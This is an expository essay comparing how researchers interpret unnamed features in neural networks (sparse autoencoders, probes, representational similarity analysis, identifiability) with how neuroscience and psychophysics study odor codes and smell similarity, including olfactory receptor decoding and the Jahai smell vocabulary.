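# Interpreting learned representations that humans have no words for: smell, proteins and AI systems

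## What it takes to interpret a representation, and what is missing without words

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own way of encoding text, images or molecules. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of studying what the network has learned. Researchers can start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can first divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Either way, they usually end by attaching a word or phrase to a part of the network.

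Some pieces of a representation are hard to describe in words. Most smells have no agreed name, biologists do not know what many proteins do, and a network may pick up regularities that no person has noticed. How much anyone can learn in such cases depends on which steps of interpretation need words.

### Representations and features

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or a network encodes an input. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it as a point in a space. The space has one axis per neuron, so the activity of 512 neurons at a given moment is a point in 512 dimensions. An input such as a photograph or the smell of an orange corresponds to a point in this space, and the distances and angles between such points make up the representational geometry.

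A feature is a component of a representation, usually a direction in the space, that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Single neurons would be the obvious candidates, but they mostly make poor ones. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that the network has more features to encode than it has neurons. It can manage this by giving each feature its own blend of neurons, as long as few features are present at once (the hypothesis of "superposition"). They therefore write the activity x as a sum:

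x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The activity is a fixed baseline b plus some amount fᵢ of each feature's direction dᵢ. This is an assumption about how networks encode things. Many concepts behave like directions, but Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which some do not. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

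A label is a human word or database entry that someone assigns to a feature or an input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a feature as a number inside the network and a concept as a quality that one can describe in ordinary language. They call a feature interpretable when its values track a single concept. This is a sensible working definition for most purposes, but it implies that a feature without a describable concept is uninterpretable, however regular its behavior. That conclusion is premature if we can know other things about a feature besides its name.

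### Probes: the label comes first

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from another network's activity. To build one for "dog", a researcher collects sentences, labels the ones that mention dogs, runs all the sentences through the network and fits a rule that separates the two groups of activity patterns. If the rule is linear, it defines a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses such directions to measure how strongly a text expresses environmental, social and governance themes.

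Probing requires labels from the start. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to make a dataset. A probe also detects only correlation, so it may show that a layer carries information about dogs even if the network never uses that information.

Another problem is that a set of examples does not fix what a concept means, as the philosopher Tim Räz argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023). A network shown photographs of airplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and the photographs fit both descriptions. Some methods avoid hand-picked examples by matching neurons against a fixed list of concepts, but they pick the best match on the list even when the right concept is not on it. Räz calls this a version of the "bad lot" argument from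 the philosophy of science.

### Sparse autoencoders: the label comes last

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) postpones the labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few active features, which it chooses out of a large dictionary. The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

Encoder: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + b

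Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The encoder turns the activity x into a long list f of feature strengths and sets any negative ones to zero (this is what ReLU does). The decoder multiplies each of the dictionary's directions (the columns of D) by its feature's strength and adds up the results to produce x̂, a copy of x. The loss penalizes the difference between x̂ and x and also, with weight λ, the total strength of the features, so training drives most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c. Some later SAEs drop the second penalty and keep only the K largest strengths for each input.

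In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons yielded 4,096 features. Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is impossible in general, but sparsity makes it feasible because far fewer combinations fit the data when most feature strengths have to be zero.

The three formulas contain no human words, but people still influence the outcome by choosing the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat text had one. An SAE's copy of a model's activity is also imperfect, so part of the representation is lost before anyone tries to name the features. When researchers replaced GPT-4's own activity with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, performance fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

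Naming features is a separate job. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares SAE features to the symbols of an unknown, "alien" language. The usual way to name a feature is to gather the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Since there can be millions of features, a language model generally does this, and a language model also scores the proposed name by using it to predict where the feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares three forms of this test. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength word by word; in detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature; in fuzzing, it decides whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The results correlated with human scores at 0.60, 0.59 and 0.69,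 respectively.

Labels thus enter an SAE study at the end, when researchers name the features and score the names. The score measures how well a phrase fits a feature. A low score alone doesn't show whether the phrase is bad, the feature is an artifact of the SAE, or the feature is sound but no phrase for it exists.

A high score can also mislead, because people tend to find plausible meanings even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, annotators gave the same direction in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A name can also be only nearly right. A feature for words that begin with "e" may stay inactive on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature responds instead. For these reasons, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability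 in NLP*, treat every description as a hypothesis and call for tests on hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the named concept but should not activate the feature.

Even when single features have good names, the features active together may not match human concepts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the whole set of features active on a word. Putting an adjective in front of a noun can switch off many of the features that the noun activated alone, which is odd if each feature stands for a property of the thing. These sets matched human category boundaries no better than the raw activity did. Some features get no convincing name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the questions of how these interact with the named ones, and whether a feature could track abnormal behavior that its automatic description doesn't hint at.

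An SAE is often the wrong tool for a concept that already has a name. Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the original activity. They argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, meaning concepts that the researcher could not have said in advance would matter. Their example is surprise, a familiar idea that might turn out to predict clicks on headlines. A feature that still has no name after it is discovered is a harder case, because even a newer method such as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns activity directly into text, has to describe it in existing words.

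### Comparing distances instead of names

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without naming anything in either. Kriegeskorte and Kievit set out the procedure. Present the same inputs to both systems, say ten odors to a mouse and to a neural network. Within each system, compute a distance for every pair of inputs:

dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Two inputs are close if they produce correlated patterns of activity (r is the ordinary correlation coefficient) and far apart if they do not. Ten odors make 45 pairs, so each system now has a table of 45 distances. Then correlate the tables:

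similarity of A and B = ρ(dᴬ, dᴮ)

The result is high when pairs that are close together in system A are also close together in system B (ρ is often a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances).

RSA is a label-free analysis, meaning that its result does not depend on naming the features or the inputs. Nobody has to match neurons in the mouse to units in the network, and "odor 7" serves as well as "lemon". Researchers can still rely on words when they choose the ten odors or arrange the results. Kriegeskorte and Kievit caution that the categories visible in one of their distance tables are obvious only because the inputs are sorted by category. RSA also yields one number for a whole geometry, so it does not show what any particular direction encodes.

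### Three ways to lack a word

People can perceive smells but share few words for them. This is the mildest form of the problem, because someone who cannot describe two odors can still judge whether they smell alike.

Experts' catalog of protein functions is partial and uneven, so a feature that matches no entry may be a mistake or a biological pattern that nobody has recorded. Researchers can test which it is with a laboratory experiment, which is slow but does not depend on the catalog. Human intuition is of little help. Sharkey and colleagues cite predicting a protein's structure from its sequence as a task that networks can do and people cannot do at all.

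Some features inside AI models represent concepts that nobody has. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues write that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it, if there was one.

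Perhaps any concept that lacks a word can be spelled out in existing words, given enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues grant this, but reply that a concept that takes a paragraph to state is hard to use or to combine with others. Failure to find a name for a concept is also only weak evidence that none exists. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool, but researchers recognized this only in retrospect.

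Failing to find a phrase for a representation is also weak evidence that there is anything to name. Räz distinguishes content that people cannot grasp from failures to represent anything, such as the errors models make on deliberately altered images. The two look alike to a researcher searching for a phrase. Researchers have no perceiver to ask and often no experiment to run outside the model, so the evidence has to come from the model's behavior.

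### Four things to want from an interpretation

A researcher may want to describe a feature, predict when it is active, control it, or recognize it in another system. Bricken and colleagues did all four with a single feature, so it is a good example for examining where having a word for a feature matters.

They described it as a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the feature was active. To predict its activity, they wrote a formula that scores text by its characters, and the score correlated with the feature's activity at 0.74. To test control, they removed the feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held the feature at its maximum, the model's output changed as the description implied. Finally, they trained a second model from a different random start, and the activity of its best-matching feature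 correlated with that of the original feature at 0.91.

Only the description needs a word by definition. A prediction needs a rule that works on new inputs, and that rule could be another neural network that nobody can interpret. Control needs a known effect, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. The 0.91 figure for recognition comes from activity alone, so it doesn't depend on anyone knowing what Arabic is.

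The researchers used the word to decide which formula to write and what change in the output to look for. Without it, they would have had to define success some other way. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* offers one. It locates a feature's meaning in the chain of causes and effects the feature belongs to, so researchers can measure which inputs raise the feature and which outputs it changes.

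### The olfactory pathway and its unlabeled code

Smell begins when odor molecules bind to receptor neurons high in the nose. In mice, each of these neurons carries one of more than 1,000 types of receptor, according to the review *Age-Related Olfactory Dysfunction*. Humans have about 400 types, according to *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex*. Neurons with the same receptor send their fibers to the same few glomeruli, small knots of connections in the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. There, mitral and tufted cells pick up the signal and carry it to several cortical areas. The main one is the piriform cortex, where the incoming connections look almost random.

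A few odors have their own channel. For example, a narrowly tuned receptor for a predator's scent connects to a circuit that makes the animal flee. Such a channel is called a labeled line, and its activity means one thing regardless of activity in other channels. The label refers to the wiring, not to words. Most odors rely on a combinatorial code, in which each odor activates many receptor types and each type responds to many odors, so only the combination identifies the smell. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* cites growing evidence that olfaction combines labeled lines with combinatorial coding.

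A combinatorial code can still have recognizable units. A glomerulus responds to many odors, but an experimenter can identify it by its receptor and find its counterpart in another mouse. An experimenter cannot do this with a neuron in the piriform cortex. The code there is unlabeled, meaning that an observer cannot infer what a neuron represents from its identity or position. Artificial networks pose the same difficulty. Bricken and colleagues matched two Arabic-script features that were number 3450 in one dictionary and number 1334 in the other, and no one could have matched them from the numbers alone.

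## Theory: what can be recovered from a code whose units have no labels

In 1999 Bettina Malnic and colleagues worked out which receptors respond to which odorants (an odorant is a single kind of odor molecule). They exposed individual receptor neurons to a family of odorants, used calcium signals to detect responses, and identified the receptor gene that each responding neuron was using. *Odor coding in the mammalian olfactory epithelium* (Kurian, Naressi and colleagues, 2021), a review Malnic co-wrote, reports that each odorant, and even each concentration of the same odorant, activated its own combination of receptors. A later study tested 125 odorants on 3,000 mouse neurons. Most of the neurons responded to one odorant or a few related ones and a minority responded to many, but the vast majority of odorants still activated a unique combination.

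If each receptor type either responds or stays silent, N types allow 2^N different patterns. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2022) gives more than 10¹⁵ patterns for the roughly 50 types in a fruit fly. For the 400 types in humans, the same formula gives about 10¹²⁰.

This is a count of patterns, and people may be able to tell far fewer odors apart. A much-quoted estimate is that humans can discriminate at least a trillion. Gerkin and Castro, in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, showed that its method could produce nearly any number from the same data, and that its formula gives an upper bound, not a lower one. Naming the ingredients of a mixture is harder still. *Primacy coding facilitates effective odor discrimination when receptor sensitivities are tuned* considers a brain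 that recognizes an odor from only a small set of receptor types, say eight. If people knew 1,000 odorants, they could identify at most six ingredients in a mixture, because with more ingredients there would be more possible mixtures than sets of receptors.

Besides having enough capacity, a useful code must reflect how similar odors are. A code that assigned patterns to odors at random would have the same capacity, but an animal could not use it to judge that two odors are alike. So the task is to recover from the receptors' activity both what is in a mixture and how similar it is to other mixtures.

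### Recovering the ingredients of a mixture

Take a nose with four receptor types, each with its own glomerulus, and three odorants that produce these patterns:

a = (1, 1, 0, 0)

b = (1, 0, 1, 0)

c = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Suppose an unknown mixture produces (1, 1, 0, 1). The third glomerulus is silent, so b is absent. Nothing else can be ruled out, so the mixture is a plus c. This inference relies on the silent glomerulus. The first one's activity doesn't help, because either a or b could cause it.

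Singh, Tchernookov and Balasubramanian (2019), in *What the odor is not*, turn this into a general method. Every receptor that stays silent eliminates all the odorants that would have activated it, and the decoder declares whatever survives to be present. The method never misses an odorant that is there, as long as each odorant activates at least one receptor. It can wrongly include an absent one if other ingredients happen to have activated all of its receptors. Let s be the chance that a given odorant binds to a given receptor, K the number of odorants in the mixture and R the number of receptor types. An absent odorant has about sR receptors that could rule it out, and each of these stays silent with probability of about e^(−sK). The chance that none of them is silent is therefore

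P(false positive) ≈ exp(−sR · e^(−sK))

With 500 receptor types, 10 odorants in the mixture and s = 0.05, this probability is less than one in a million. With 10,000 possible odorants to rule out, the decoder still gets the whole mixture right about 99.8% of the time. The formula also shows that decoding can fail if sR is small, because few receptors could rule out any given odorant, or if sK is large, because hardly any receptor stays silent. Singh and colleagues cite measured values of s of about 14% in fruit flies and 4% in humans, which fit the numbers of receptors these species have. The narrow tuning that Kurian and colleagues describe in mice need not be a problem, because even at s = 1%, a mouse with 1,100 receptor types would have about 11 that respond to each odorant.

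A more serious difficulty is that one odorant can block a receptor that another would activate. The receptor may then stay silent, and the decoder will wrongly rule out the second odorant. *Antagonistic odor interactions in olfactory sensory neurons are widespread* reports such suppression in freely breathing mice, in mixtures of up to 12 odors and even in narrowly tuned neurons. This undermines the guarantee that the method never misses an ingredient.

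Krishnamurthy and colleagues approach the same problem through compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. Write the mixture as a list x of concentrations, one for each possible odorant, and the receptor responses as y = Rx, where R is now a table of how strongly each receptor responds to each odorant. There are fewer receptors than odorants, so many different mixtures fit the same responses. But natural odors are sparse (food odors typically contain 3 to 40 molecules), so the decoder can look for a mixture with few ingredients:

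Choose x̂ to minimize ‖y − Rx̂‖² + λ(|x̂₁| + |x̂₂| + |x̂₃| + …)

If at most K of N odorants are present and the entries of R are random, theorems guarantee that roughly K log N receptors are enough. For 10 odorants out of 10,000, that is about 92 receptors, up to a constant factor.

Real receptors are not random, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried the decoder on measured responses of 24 fruit fly receptor types to 110 odorants. It recovered 67% of mixtures with up to five ingredients almost perfectly. It did equally well after they scrambled the table of responses, which suggests that decoding depends on the overall spread of responses rather than on which receptor binds which odorant. In larger simulated noses, *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* finds that adding structure to the table, so that receptors partly repeat one another, distorts the distances between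 odors. These results assume that the response to a mixture is the sum of the responses to its ingredients. That is reasonable when receptors are far from saturated, but it also fails when one odorant blocks a receptor's response to another.

The penalty in this formula is also used to train SAEs. But both odor decoders start with a table of what each odorant does to each receptor, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary and the feature strengths together from recorded activity alone. Theorems about decoding with a known table therefore do not cover SAEs.

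### Two brains with different wiring

Beyond the glomeruli, the wiring looks disordered. The Kavli Foundation's *Widespread Connections Among Neurons Help the Brain Distinguish Smells* quotes the neuroscientist Shyam Srinivasan, who found no order in the piriform connections of any species. Each odor activates about 10% of piriform neurons, scattered throughout the region.

This may be useful for learning. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* describes a simulation in which a linear classifier had to learn randomly assigned labels, "appetitive" or "aversive", for odor mixtures. When the classifier used receptor activity directly, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the number of mixtures grew. The simulation then passed the activity to a larger population of neurons, each of which took input from eight glomeruli chosen at random, as neurons in the corresponding part of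 the fly brain do. Almost any 150 of these neurons were enough to classify 230 mixtures nearly perfectly. Performance suffered when some of the neurons drew mostly on a preferred set of glomeruli, especially with noisy receptors. But the labels had nothing to do with how the odors smelled, and an animal also has to treat similar odors alike.

We can see how random wiring affects similarity by sending a, b and c into two small brains of six cortical neurons each. Every neuron adds or subtracts the activity of each glomerulus, with signs chosen as if by coin toss.

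| Neuron | Brain 1: signs | Response to a, b, c | Brain 2: signs | Response to a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + − + | 2, 0, 1 | + − + − | 0, 2, −1 |
| 2 | + − + + | 0, 2, 1 | − + + + | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | − + + − | 0, 0, −1 | + + + + | 2, 2, 1 |
| 4 | + + + − | 2, 2, −1 | + + − − | 2, 0, −1 |
| 5 | − − + + | −2, 0, 1 | − + + − | 0, 0, −1 |
| 6 | + − − − | 0, 0, −1 | + + + − | 2, 2, −1 |

The same odor produces quite different activity in the two brains, but the angles between odors are roughly the same:

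| Pair | Glomeruli | Brain 1 | Brain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 60° | 66° | 48° |
| a and c | 90° | 104° | 104° |
| b and c | 90° | 90° | 104° |

This happens because the product of one neuron's responses to a and b is a noisy estimate of their overlap at the glomeruli. The product also contains terms that mix different glomeruli, but these are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel on average. Averaging over n neurons shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√n. With six neurons the errors are over ten degrees, but with hundreds of thousands they would almost disappear. Real neurons also have thresholds, which change the angles, but very similar inputs still produce similar outputs.

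A decoder for brain 1 can subtract neuron 2's response from neuron 1's. The result is 2 for odor a, −2 for b and 0 for c, which identifies all three. In brain 2 the same subtraction gives 0 for a, 2 for b and −2 for c, so the decoder misidentifies every odor. It fails because neuron 1 in one brain does not inherently correspond to neuron 1 in the other.

An observer who knows that both brains smelled the same three odors can repair the decoder, even without knowing what the odors are. Least squares finds the simplest linear mapping that turns brain 2's three patterns into brain 1's. Applying the old decoder after this mapping subtracts neuron 1's activity from neuron 4's in brain 2, which gives the correct values of 2, −2 and 0. The repaired decoder works for any odor, because in both brains it computes twice the difference between the second and third glomeruli. This is lucky, since a mapping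 fitted to three odors is guaranteed to work only for blends of those three. With four glomeruli, it takes four independent odors to determine the mapping fully.

### How differently wired brains can agree

People agree that roses and lilies belong together even though they have no access to each other's neurons. Evan Schaffer and colleagues (2018) explained how this could happen with random wiring. They imaged odor responses in living animals and modeled the connections from the olfactory bulb to the cortex. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*, similar inputs still produced correlated representations in the piriform cortex, so different brains could agree about the quality of odors.

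The small brains above illustrate the mechanism. Suppose each brain learns that a is "floral", then scores an odor by multiplying each cortical neuron's response to it by that neuron's response to a and adding up the products. In brain 1 the total is 12 for a, 4 for b and −2 for c. In brain 2 it is 12, 8 and −2. If any total above 3 counts as floral, both brains classify b as floral and c as not floral, though neither was trained on b.

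If the threshold were 5, the two brains would disagree about b. With more neurons, both brains' totals for b would move toward half their total for a, and they would rarely disagree. This may help explain the size of the piriform cortex. Schaffer estimated that scientists could account for only about 50,000 of its roughly one million neurons in humans. In the model, telling odors apart and sorting them takes far fewer neurons than the cortex contains, but generalizing consistently may take all of them.

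Neuroscience News reports that even a very small overlap in experience was enough for two brains to agree on new odors. These were simulated brains, though the researchers also tested the model on data from fruit flies. The result requires both brains to receive much the same pattern of similarities between odors from their glomeruli, so it may not hold for two animals with very different receptors. The brains also agree only on which odors go together.

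The assumption of random wiring is also open to doubt, since researchers may have missed order that exists. NIH's *Scientists create detailed map of odor receptors* (2026) describes how two teams mapped millions of receptor neurons in the noses of mice and found more order than the loose arrangement researchers had long assumed. Piriform neurons also connect to one another, and these connections can change with experience. Simons Foundation's *In Olfactory System, a Balance of Randomness and Order* (2020) recounts recordings in mice in which some pairs of odors had more similar representations in the cortex than in the bulb, the opposite of what would be expected from random feedforward wiring. A similar experiment in fruit flies did fit the random model.

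The two halves of a single brain provide another test. Each half of the olfactory cortex gets signals directly from the nostril on its own side and indirectly, through the other half, from the opposite nostril. If these connections were random, a neuron's responses to the two nostrils should be unrelated. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* reports that in mice they are correlated, and that a decoder trained on responses to one nostril works well on responses to the other. Its models can explain the match if connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, but not if connections are purely random. On this account, the brain fits a mapping much as the observer did above, using every odor that reaches both nostrils as a matched pair. The two sides of a mouse's brain therefore seem to have a mapping between them, although Schaffer's argument shows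 that two randomly wired cortices can agree without one.

### What distances cannot settle

Suppose the observer does not know which odors match and has only the distances among three unlabeled patterns in each brain. At the glomeruli, the squared distance is 2 between a and b, 3 between a and c, and 3 between b and c. The observer can pick out c because a and b are closer to each other than either is to c. But swapping a and b leaves every distance the same, so the observer cannot use distances alone to tell which is which.

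In brain 1, the squared distances from c are 22 for a and 14 for b, which seems to break the tie. In brain 2, both are 22. The difference in brain 1 comes from its particular wiring, so it can't be used to tell which pattern in brain 2 is a, and it would fade if the brain had more neurons. Measuring the three odors more precisely doesn't help either.

Adding a fourth odor might remove the ambiguity. The pattern d = (0, 1, 0, 1) does so because it is closer to a than to b. Adding e = (0, 0, 1, 1) as well restores the ambiguity, since the observer can now swap a with b and d with e at the same time. This is the same as exchanging the second and third glomeruli in every pattern, and any set of odors that looks the same after such an exchange has the same problem.

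Large collections of real odors are probably too irregular for exact ties, but near ties cause the same problem when measurements are noisy. One outside fact can break a tie, such as the identity of a single glomerulus or one odor known to be the same in both brains. RSA avoids this problem because the researcher already knows which inputs match. Without that knowledge, the researcher may still be able to match the two systems by comparing distances, but even a perfect match would not show that a particular odor is lemon.

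### Identifiability in artificial networks

A trained network has no glomeruli that an observer could look up, and nobody knows the true list of features behind its inputs. Identifiability theory asks how much of that list the network's activity determines. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, suppose that the world has hidden variables z, such as whether a scene contains an elephant. These produce the data x = g(z), and the network turns the data into activity y = f(x). Both steps can be complicated and nonlinear. Under certain conditions, however, a network trained to classify its inputs ends up with activity that is a linear function of the hidden variables:

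y = Az

The matrix A is unknown and can differ between networks. Like the two brains, two networks trained on the same world can therefore have activity that looks different. If neither has lost any information, a linear mapping still connects them, and matched inputs are enough to fit it. A random matrix with many rows roughly preserves distances, but an arbitrary A can stretch some directions and squash others, so two networks could encode the same variables and still score poorly on RSA.

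Klindt and colleagues gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activity for the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. Ten further examples supported the finding, and adding up the pixels did not have the same effect. The equation y = Az predicts this result, but the test used only a few simple scenes.

The theorem assumes that hidden variables generated the data, that they can in principle be recovered from it, that all of them matter for the task, and that training reached the best possible solution. Each condition may fail in practice. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and it does little to make a network represent variables that do not help with its task. For text, it is far from clear what the hidden variables would be, or whether a sentence determines them. Sharkey and colleagues cite features that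 do not behave like directions, which suggests that the linear form does not always hold.

Even where y = Az holds, the features are still mixed together. Klindt and colleagues separate them using sparse coding, of which the SAE is one form. If only a few features are active at a time and A satisfies the conditions of compressed sensing, sparse coding can recover the features even when they outnumber the neurons. It recovers them "up to permutation", which means that their order is arbitrary. The scale of their strengths is also arbitrary, since doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its strength leaves y unchanged.

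Sparsity thus narrows the possibilities from every linear mixture to the same features in a different order. An observer can often tell the entries apart by how often they are active and which others are active with them. Features that are symmetric in these respects, as a and b are, can't be told apart without looking at the inputs or outputs. The guarantee covers only ideal sparse coding, but an SAE computes its feature strengths in a single step and may miss the sparsest solution. In practice, SAEs retrained on the same activity do not always find the same dictionary.

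Klindt and colleagues propose judging the recovered features by how interpretable people find them, since the true features are unknown. A correctly recovered feature that nobody recognizes would score poorly on this test.

### Reading a code from the weights

Everything so far has relied on recorded activity. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) instead look at a network's weights, and mostly only at whether each is positive, negative or zero. They study small networks that learn logical formulas, such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄".

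Their hypothesis, feature channel coding, is that a network assigns each combination of inputs a set of neurons, which serves as its code. Say the code for "x₃ and x₆" consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs then have positive weights to these two neurons, and each neuron computes

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

The logical AND of two inputs is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each combination of inputs has its own code, and one neuron may take part in several codes, so its activity looks confusing when taken alone. But inputs in the same combination have the same pattern of signs across the neurons, and a researcher can find them by comparing columns in the table of weights.

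Adler and colleagues found such codes in networks trained in the ordinary way, far more often than chance would predict. For some of these networks, they could read off the whole computation without running the network on any input. Accuracy collapses when a formula gets too long for the network, and the codes suggest this happens because the network runs out of room for codes that overlap only a little.

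An earlier paper by the same researchers proves that networks can compute many "and" operations accurately with such codes, but not that training must produce them. The evidence that training does so comes mainly from networks with one hidden layer and from logical formulas. Adler and colleagues conjecture that a softer form of the same logic lies behind much of what larger networks do, and they have preliminary results for slightly more complex networks. Their method also starts from columns with known identities, because the researchers chose x₃ and x₆ themselves. In the middle of a large language model, the incoming columns are unlabeled mixtures, so researchers have to untangle the codes layer by layer from the input before they can say what is being combined.

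## Psychophysics: measuring smells by similarity instead of description

In 1914 Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, argued that there could be no science of odor until people could measure the "likenesses and differences" between smells. "If you are ambitious to found a new science, measure a smell," he advised (quoted in Gerkin and Wiltschko, 2022, *Digitizing Smell*). Measuring how alike two smells are does not require a name for either.

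Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, is harder for smell than for sight or hearing. Lights differ in wavelength and tones in frequency, but odors have no obvious physical scale, so researchers have often asked people to describe smells in words.

### What descriptor ratings leave out

An odor descriptor is a word, such as "floral", that people use to describe a smell. In a typical study, raters score each smell on a fixed list of descriptors, and their average scores form the smell's profile. *Perceptual metrics for odorants* (Kumari, Besold and Spranger, 2023) uses a dataset in which 55 people scored 480 molecules on 20 descriptors, including "bakery", "sweaty" and "burnt".

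An odor's profile depends on which descriptors are on the list. Two odors that differ only in mustiness get the same profile if "musty" is not on the list. If the list contains three near-synonyms for "fruity", fruitiness counts three times in any distance between profiles. No standard list exists. Sajan, Sluis and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchies of smell*, gathered descriptors from 14 collections of odor data and had 617 left after merging variant spellings. Most of these appeared in only one collection. The seven collections they used to train prediction models had between 113 and 762 descriptors each.

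Individual raters also disagree. In one experiment, English speakers who smelled cinnamon called it spicy, smoky, candy, wine and potpourri, among other things (Medical Xpress, 2015). Most people can name only about half of a set of everyday odors such as peanut butter and strawberry, according to *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*. They do much better when they can choose from several names, as *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?* notes, so at least part of the difficulty is in finding the word rather than perceiving the smell.

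Averaging over many raters helps. *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* describes odor profiles as stable across raters. Researchers can check this by comparing the averages from two halves of a panel. But a stable profile may still reflect what people know about the sources of odors. In *From meaning to perception*, Amann and Agirrezabal (2022) relay the suggestion that people may group floral notes together because they come from flowers rather than because they smell alike.

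### Jahai speakers and the claim that smells are ineffable

If people everywhere struggled to name smells, the cause might be a weak link between smell and language in the human brain. Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult tested this in *Odors are expressible in language* (2014) with speakers of Jahai, a language spoken by hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula. Jahai has about a dozen words that refer only to smells. *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors* gives two examples: *ltpɨt* covers the fragrance of flowers, perfumes and bearcats, and *plʔeŋ* covers the smells of blood, raw fish and raw meat.

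In *Effing the ineffable*, Trott describes a study in which ten Jahai speakers and ten English speakers named 12 scratch-and-sniff odors and a set of colors. The colors were a control for speakers who are vague about everything. Jahai speakers named odors as easily as colors. English speakers gave answers five times longer for odors than for colors, even though the odors were familiar to them and not necessarily to the Jahai.

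Majid, Burenhult and colleagues followed this up in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures* (2018), with 30 Jahai speakers, 30 Dutch speakers and 37 odorants. The Jahai speakers gave 22 different responses in total and took about 2 seconds to answer, compared with 707 responses and about 13 seconds for the Dutch speakers. Most of the Dutch answers named a source, such as manure or flowers, while 99.5% of the Jahai answers were abstract smell words.

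The Jahai speakers also agreed with one another more. Some of that agreement is expected when everyone uses so few words, but their words also tracked the odorants more closely than the Dutch words did. The researchers chose odorants to suit what they knew of Jahai smell words, which somewhat favored the Jahai, and the groups also differed in schooling and smoking. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a biological barrier to naming smells. The two groups' first facial reactions to the odorants were similar, though the correlations were modest (0.52 for tightening the eyelids and 0.46 for lowering the brow).

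The shortage of smell words in English thus seems to be at least partly cultural. Researchers can easily miss richer vocabularies elsewhere. *Does aroma influence Indigenous and local people's selection and utilization of plants?* reviewed 29 works and found that only 12 studied local terms for smells and tastes, while the rest used Western categories such as "pleasant" or "strong".

Even so, a Jahai speaker who calls two odors *plʔeŋ* has not said how alike they are. A good vocabulary makes smells easier to talk about, but it does not provide the measure Bell wanted.

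### From molecules to an angle

People can rate how similar two smells are without describing either. Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, asked 139 people to sniff pairs of jars and mark how similar they smelled on a line from "not at all" to "highly". The jars held 64 mixtures, each of 4 to 43 molecules. The researchers had diluted each molecule until it smelled about as strong as the others.

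They then tried to predict the ratings from chemistry alone. Software computed 1,433 properties of each molecule, many of them obscure statistics about how its atoms connect, and the researchers scaled each property to run from 0 to 1. To see how the prediction works, suppose there are only two properties and three molecules:

p = (1, 0)

q = (0, 1)

s = (0.5, 0.5)

Snitz and colleagues first measured the distance between two mixtures by averaging the distances from every ingredient of one to every ingredient of the other. This fails for a mixture of p and q. Because p is far from q, the mixture's average distance from itself is 0.71, the same as its average distance from s. In the real data, once the researchers excluded comparisons of a mixture with itself, mixtures that were farther apart by this measure even tended to smell more alike.

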